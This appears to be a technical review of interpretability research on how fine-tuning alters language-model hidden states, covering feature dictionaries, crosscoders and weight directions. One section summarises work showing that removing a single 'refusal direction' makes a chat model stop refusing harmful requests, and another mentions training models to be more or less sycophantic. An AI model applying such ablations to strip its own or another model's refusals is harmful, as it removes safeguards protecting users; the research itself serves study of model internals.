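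In the main experiment $m$ was 6. Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers of 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions. Nothing in the training penalised the deleted rules explicitly. To measure behaviour, they counted how often the model's own sequences used a deleted rule. To measure representation, they replaced a kept rule in an input $x$ with a deleted synonym, giving $Rx$, and compared the hidden states:

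$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big],$$

where $\hat h$ is the hidden state with each coordinate standardised. After pretraining, $q^R$ is close to 1, because synonyms have nearly the same hidden state.

The model's use of deleted rules fell quickly from 50% to almost zero, while $q^R$ stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During those steps, the model hardly ever produced a deleted rule but could still interpret one in its context and predict what came next.

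The time to suppress a rule at level $\ell$ grew roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions kept. With three expansions kept, rules at the top level should take $3^{1.5}$, or about 5, times as long to disappear as those at the bottom. Luo and colleagues derive this from the size of the change in the next-token probabilities, which sets the size of the first gradient step. At the bottom level, each kept continuation goes from probability $1/m$ to $1/m_{\text{keep}}$ and each deleted one from $1/m$ to 0. With three of six expansions kept, all six probabilities change by $1/6$, so the squared changes add up to $6 \times 1/36 = 1/6$. In general, the sum is $1/m_{\text{keep}} - 1/m$, so when few expansions are kept, the typical change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m_{\text{keep}}}$. Each further level contributes another such factor. Luo and colleagues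 acknowledge that the step from gradient size to training time is justified only at the bottom level, where a linearised version of the network matched the real one. At higher levels the linearised version was too slow.

The slow loss of the representations had a different cause. Adam takes steps of roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. In $t$ steps, a weight travels about $\eta t$ if it keeps moving in the same direction, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if its steps have random signs. The time needed to travel a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ under a steady gradient and to $1/\eta^2$ under noise. Across three learning rates, the time taken to suppress deleted rules scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time taken to lose their representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$. A learning rate ten times lower should thus delay suppression tenfold and the loss of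 representations a hundredfold.

Two other experiments support this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, and the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed or prevented the representations' decay without changing the initial suppression. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ sped up the representations' decay when $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was shorter than the time the noise would have taken. In the long supervised runs that Li and colleagues used to erase information, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is about 33,000 steps, roughly how long most of the invisible part took to disappear.

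These measurements provide little evidence about whether the coordinates changed. $q^R$ compares two inputs within the same checkpoint, so it would stay roughly the same if all the hidden states were rotated together, and a representation that is intact by this measure could still have moved.

The later loss may not be erasure either. At each checkpoint, Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes on kept rules only and tested them on deleted ones. These probes fail if the information disappears, but also if the model starts to encode deleted rules separately from kept ones. The model did lose the ability to use the deleted rules, since its predictions after them got worse at about the same time.

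When training on the full grammar resumed between the two timescales, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them, but this advantage mostly disappeared once the representations had decayed. The early advantage agrees with the quick revival that Jain and colleagues found, and its later loss suggests a time limit on that revival, though the relearning test used only one seed.

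The separation was much shorter in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before 100 steps, and signs of representational loss appeared after about 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of what the model had seen in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, the model took almost as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen it took to learn it. In code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, they found a similar separation only "in limited cases", so their description of it as a general phenomenon of fine-tuning is premature.

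### Separating a changed readout from changed coordinates

The reparameterisation hypothesis is defined for a specific layer and token position, and Laubrock's results show why both must be specified. On the authorship question, OLMo 2's text states stayed readable in nearly the same coordinates. At the answer position, the information stayed readable but in different directions, so the readability form also holds there, while the compensation form fails because the answers changed. In Gemma 3, even readability declined at the answer position. A claim that fine-tuning "preserved the representation" can therefore be true of a document's words but false at the position where the model answers a question about the document.

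Frozen and refitted probes can't separate the two accounts on their own. A combination of probes, answers and exchanged states can:

| Measurement | Compensated change of coordinates | Unchanged text states, changed readout |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Stay the same | Change |
| Frozen probe on the text | Fails if its direction turns far enough | Works |
| Refitted probe on the text | Works | Works |
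| Exchanging text states directly | Disrupts the answers if the map is large | Has little effect |
| Exchanging text states through a fitted map | Has little effect | Has little effect, and the map is close to the identity |
| Exchanging states after the text directly | Disrupts the answers if the map is large | Transfers the change in the answers |

If swapping the text states transfers the changed answers, as it did for negation in OLMo 2, fine-tuning has changed what those states represent. The swap should cover many layers, because testing layer 16 alone would have missed most of the effect in OLMo 2.

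Laubrock exchanged states only directly, without a fitted map, but the results suggest that the final position kept some of its old coordinates. From layer 20 onwards, transferring the state at that position alone from the SFT version of OLMo 2 to the base model carried over 89% of the SFT version's repair for negated statements, so the base model's later layers must have been able to use that state. Repeating the exchange through a map fitted on unrelated prompts would show whether the missing 11% was due to a change of coordinates. If the map recovered it, some reparameterisation had occurred alongside the change in readout.

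## Fixed features used differently

Laubrock found that fine-tuning changed the hidden states where a model forms its answer more than it changed those of the text being judged. A change of coordinates could explain this. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's existing features, the directions it adds together to build a hidden state, unchanged but makes them activate more, less or in new contexts, and perhaps adds a few new ones.

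### How a direction can turn while every feature stays put

Suppose a hidden state is a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $z_i$ that is zero for most inputs. A change of coordinates moves the directions and keeps the strengths. Reuse keeps the directions and changes the strengths:

$$h_{\text{moved}} = \sum_i z_i\,Gd_i + b, \qquad h_{\text{reused}} = \sum_i z'_i\,d_i.$$

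Using the same features differently can be enough to rotate a separating direction by a large angle. Suppose reasoning prompts activate feature $d_1$ with strength 1 and trivia prompts don't, so the difference of class means is $d_1$. After fine-tuning, reasoning prompts also activate $d_2$, a feature at right angles to $d_1$, with strength 2. The difference of means is now $d_1 + 2d_2$, which is 63 degrees from the old one, although neither feature has moved. Nabi measured the same average angle after GRPO.

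The gap between the class means would distinguish these cases. In the example, the gap along $d_1$ is still 1 and the total gap has grown to 2.24. If the whole space had instead rotated, moving the separating direction by 63 degrees, the total gap would still be 1 and the gap along $d_1$ would have shrunk to 0.45. Nabi could measure both gaps from the hidden states he saved.

However, the two accounts overlap. If a linear function of the old state gives $z_1$, then adding $2z_1d_2$ to every state is an invertible linear map, a shear. So the affine form of the reparameterisation hypothesis includes this example, but the rotation form doesn't. Neither form covers more complicated context-dependent reuse, such as a feature that now fires only when two others are both active.

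### Learning a dictionary of features

Nobody knows a model's features in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder scores every feature, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions for the kept features, which are columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Together, the columns form a dictionary, usually with many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Training adjusts all the weights to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

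Suppose someone trains a dictionary on the base model, and fine-tuning then rotates the hidden states by $R$. The new states are sums of the directions $Rd_i$, which the dictionary doesn't contain. In 2,304 dimensions, the hidden size of Gemma 2 2B, a randomly rotated feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the nearest of 65,536 randomly placed features, so the dictionary would reconstruct the new states badly. If it still reconstructs them well, fine-tuning can't have rotated the whole space by a large angle.

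A dictionary can still reconstruct states well after a small rotation. If it reconstructed a state perfectly and fine-tuning turns that state by an angle $\theta$, the old combination of features, suitably rescaled, leaves a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the squared length unexplained. This is 3% at 10 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees. Other features can explain part of the remainder, so reconstruction may stay good under somewhat larger rotations. It can also stay good after a large rotation that affects little of the variance. A property that accounts for 1% of the variance could turn by 90 degrees and reduce the variance explained by only about one percentage point. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a given separating direction has stayed the same.

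### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions. They replaced a model's hidden states with an SAE's reconstructions, ran the later layers, and measured the loss on ordinary text. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE gave nearly the same loss as one trained on the chat model, and results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

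The usual score for this test, the share of loss recovered, makes most dictionaries look good because it compares them with replacing the hidden states with zeros. Mistral's chat model has a loss of 1.70 with its own hidden states and 10.37 with zeros. A dictionary that recovers 99% of the difference still raises the loss by 0.09, which increases perplexity by 9%. Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic. The base dictionary also used more features per token than the chat dictionary, as one would expect if some features had changed direction slightly and others had to compensate.

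The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusual amount. It also failed on hidden states with unusually large norms, which occurred on less than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and newlines. Kissane and colleagues left these hidden states out of the main comparison. They didn't test whether a fitted map would have made the dictionary work for Gemma, so the failure on the pair most likely to have changed coordinates remains unexplained.

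*Feature Drift*, a larger study by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), covered six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Its dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. The share of variance that the reconstruction left unexplained was 7% to 8% higher for chat models reading chats than for base models reading web text. Most of the increase came from the change of text. Giving the base model chats instead of web text added about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

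If those figures are percentage points of variance, switching models did about as much damage as rotating every state by 8 to 10 degrees would. A large rotation of the whole space is very unlikely in these models. The Qwen dictionaries lost almost nothing, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries transferred only because the states had hardly moved. On identical web text, 13% to 17% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between their base and chat states. For these tokens, the two states shared only 10% to 50% of the features active in either. The dictionary's squared error on the chat state was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two states. They conclude that fine-tuning changed which features fire, which they call *feature drift*.

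That error ratio is a weaker test than it looks. A dictionary that returned only zeros would score 0.5 on two states of equal length at right angles, and 5 if their cosine were 0.9. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 is therefore informative only if most of the cosines were fairly close to 0.9.

### The refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues' most direct evidence for reuse comes from refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had shown that a chat model stops refusing when one direction is removed, the difference between its mean states for harmful and harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction by combining the 64 features of the base dictionary that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model. They then did the same with the features that responded most selectively in the base model.

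| Features selected from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of responses to harmful requests still safe after removal | Share of harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's responses | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| Base model's responses | 0.34 | about 0.7 | below 0.05 |

Only 5 of the 64 features were in both sets, so mostly different features from the same dictionary responded to harmful requests after fine-tuning. The chat model's set controlled refusal. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length. The rest could be other old features or new directions missing from the dictionary. The comparison also mixes the effects of fine-tuning and prompt format, because the chat states came from the end of a chat template and the base states came from a newline. Running the chat model on the plain format would help separate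 them.

### When hidden states look stable and their codes don't

The results in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seem at first to contradict the idea of a stable basis. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passed the hidden states through dictionaries trained on the original model. He then compared the hidden states and the lists of feature strengths, or *codes*, before and after fine-tuning.

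| Training task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

All the values are cosines, and Chopra's introduction gives the lowest as 0.509. He concludes that the stable hidden states mask substantial semantic drift. This could be right, but two properties of the measurements would produce a similar pattern even without such drift.

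Sparse codes can magnify small shifts, because a feature drops to zero when its score falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and four features score $(1.05, 1.05, 0.95, 0.95)$. Fine-tuning changes the scores to $(0.95, 1.05, 1.05, 0.95)$. The cosine between the two lists of scores is 0.998. But the first code contains features 1 and 2, and the second contains features 2 and 3, so the cosine between the codes is 0.5.

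The cosine between hidden states can also overstate their similarity. The vectors $(7, 1)$ and $(7, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.96, but they point in opposite directions once we subtract their shared component, $(7, 0)$. The few very large coordinates in a residual stream can have the same effect if they hardly vary between inputs, so an uncentred cosine of 0.96 is compatible with a large change in the coordinates that do vary.

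To measure how much the thresholds contribute, Chopra could add random vectors of the same length as the observed shifts to the original hidden states and recompute the codes. If the cosine between the original and recomputed codes also fell to about 0.56, the low value would mostly reflect the dictionary's sensitivity. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning must have moved the states in directions that affect the features unusually strongly. Even then, different codes in a fixed dictionary could mean either that the model uses old features differently or that the features' directions have changed.

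His analysis of the shifts themselves reveals more about rotation. After he subtracted the average shift, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variation at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. A rotation of the whole space would normally spread the shifts over many directions, so the early layers seem to have changed in a simpler way, unless one direction already dominated the original states.

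His claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has weaker support. It is based on finding 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method takes the 10 most disrupted features for each unusual direction of change. The difference therefore only reflects three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features at layer 25, and that maths performance depended on features in that subset. A large rotation would have changed the scores of most features, so this result favours reuse of existing features.

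### Dictionaries shared between checkpoints

A dictionary trained only on the base model can't represent features that appear during fine-tuning. A *crosscoder* can, because it learns from both checkpoints. It reads the two hidden states for the same token, computes one sparse code, and reconstructs each state with a separate decoder:

$$\hat h_{\text{old}} = W_{\text{old}}\,z + b_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{new}}\,z + b_{\text{new}}.$$

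Each feature has one direction per checkpoint. If both directions have substantial length, the checkpoints share the feature. If the direction in the old checkpoint has almost no length, the feature appears to be new.

Finding many shared features with a crosscoder is not evidence against a rotation, because if fine-tuning rotated all the states, the crosscoder could rotate $W_{\text{new}}$ to match and keep the same code. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains crosscoders on pairs of different models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have no common coordinates. Testing whether fine-tuning moved the basis requires comparing each shared feature's directions in the base and fine-tuned models.

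New features are also hard to count. Earlier crosscoder studies had found concepts with no direction in the base model, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can produce this result artificially. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and its true direction in the base model has length 0.1. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length, training sets the learned length $s$ to minimise $(0.1 - s)^2 + \lambda s$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 or more, the best $s$ is zero, so a feature that was weak in the base model looks new. When Minder and colleagues instead limited the number of active features, they still found some that were specific to the chat model, including several related to refusal.

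That method can also undercount new features. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), shared features take up most of the limited feature slots because they help reconstruct both models, so the crosscoder rarely selects features specific to fine-tuning. The proposed remedy reserves some features for differences between the checkpoints and adds a loss term for those differences. Any count of new features therefore depends on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity, and current counts do not establish how many features fine-tuning adds.

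The type of training seems to matter as well. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same base on identical data and found that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many highly specialised features. Disabling the features they linked to generalisation harmed the models trained by reinforcement learning, and amplifying the same features improved the base models. The improvement in the base models suggests that these features already had usable directions before training.

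Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features through 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one SAE on the pooled states of the original model and all the checkpoints, so every feature had a fixed direction by construction. About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Most of the features that strengthened marked formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps, while those that weakened included features for the entities and units in the problems.

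Because the directions are fixed, this method would represent a rotation as two features with the same meaning, one that fades and one that grows. The labels Du and colleagues report don't seem to describe such pairs, but a proper check would search the whole dictionary for them.

Their intervention is better evidence that the basis did not change. They added the directions of the growing features to the original model's states at layer 27. Its accuracy, with answers counted as correct only if they were in the required format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after GRPO. The share of answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% after GRPO. The original model's final computation could evidently use these directions without a fitted map. Most of the gain came from formatting, since accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

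### Stable directions in the weights

A compensated rotation would also leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. In the singular value decomposition $W_{\text{in}} = U\Sigma V^\top$, the columns of $V$ are the input directions, those of $U$ are the output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths that connect them. Compensating for a rotation $R$ of the residual stream turns $W_{\text{in}}$, which reads from the stream, into

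$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top = U\Sigma(RV)^\top.$$

For a matrix that reads from the stream, $R$ rotates all the input directions and leaves the output directions and strengths unchanged. For a matrix that writes to the stream, $R$ rotates the output directions instead.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading directions on both sides stayed closely aligned after fine-tuning, in language and vision models. Putting the pretrained directions back into a fine-tuned BERT model while keeping its new strengths hardly changed performance, whereas using random directions badly reduced it. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't greatly rotate the directions that the layers use most.

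The evidence for a special, reusable basis is weaker. Yu and colleagues found that the directions stayed stable mainly because the updates were small compared with the pretrained weights. A small update can't turn a strong direction far. For example, an off-diagonal change of 0.01 turns the leading direction of $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ by 0.06 degrees, but it turns the leading direction of $\mathrm{diag}(1.01, 1)$ by 32 degrees. Lower-ranked directions often have nearly equal strengths, so they may turn a lot even if the layer computes almost the same function.

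They also trained only a small block of coefficients that connects the leading pretrained directions, and got competitive results on language tasks with 0.2% of the parameters. The block can connect any input direction to any output direction, so it can rotate states within that subspace as well as strengthen or weaken them, although they describe this as reweighting within a fixed basis. The result shows that the leading subspace is sufficient for these tasks, but it doesn't show that each direction within it keeps its role.

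### Rewriting, reweighting and the choice of units

Wang and colleagues give the most explicit account of preference training as reuse of existing features, distinguishing between rewriting a model's geometry and reweighting it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to increase or reduce two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen MLP units that predicted it, then found the main directions of variation among those units.

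| Training | Average angle between old and new subspaces | Separation in the old subspace, relative to the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22° to 28° | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| DPO from the base model | 4° to 10° | 1.00 to 1.10 |

Even after supervised fine-tuning, the old subspace separated the presence and absence of the behaviour almost as well as the new one, so "rewriting" is a strong word for the change. DPO preserved the geometry better, but it may also have changed the behaviour less. For each behaviour, the DPO runs meant to increase and reduce it ended within 0.04 of each other on both reported scores, while the corresponding supervised runs differed by up to 0.44. A fairer comparison would match the methods by how much they change the behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stable geometry doesn't establish which other mechanism changed the behaviour.

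More importantly, their measurements can't detect a compensated rotation of the residual stream, because it leaves every MLP unit's activation unchanged. The angles in the table therefore describe only changes in which units respond to a behaviour.

### A shift that every input shares

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a simpler trace. Researchers compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects with their base models. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states over 10,000 unrelated texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this average difference corresponded to words such as "Culinary". Adding it to that model's hidden states while it answered unrelated prompts made its answers resemble the training data.

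If the shift were the same for every input, $G$ would be the identity, a frozen probe would need only a new threshold, and a few features would fire on every input. The averages alone don't show that the shift is constant, because averaging removes differences between texts. The shift seems to depend on narrow training data, since mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text largely removed the trace in the one model tested this way.

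### How to separate a moved basis from a reused one

The most useful experiment would use a fitted map to transfer a base-model dictionary to the fine-tuned model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses affine maps to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. For two checkpoints, this is equivalent to mapping each new state back to the old coordinates and applying the original dictionary. The map should be fitted on separate text, and a rotation should be tried before a general affine map, which could absorb some kinds of reuse.

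| Measurement | Large rotation of the basis | Same basis, features reused |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary on the new states | Reconstructs them badly | Reconstructs them well |
| Dictionary carried through the fitted rotation | Reconstructs them well | Does no better than the original dictionary |
| Features active on the same input, after the rotation | Mostly the same as before | Different where the model's use of them has changed |
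| A shared feature's two crosscoder directions | Differ by the same rotation for every feature | Nearly parallel |
| Adding an old feature's direction to the new model | Has the old effect only after the rotation | Has the old effect directly |

New features would leave errors that neither dictionary can remove, and a crosscoder trained on both checkpoints could then look for those features. Gemma v1 2B is an obvious place to start because the original dictionary is known to fail there. If a single rotation restored both the reconstruction and the old codes on new text, Gemma would be a much clearer case of reparameterisation than any pair of checkpoints on which the dictionary already transfers.
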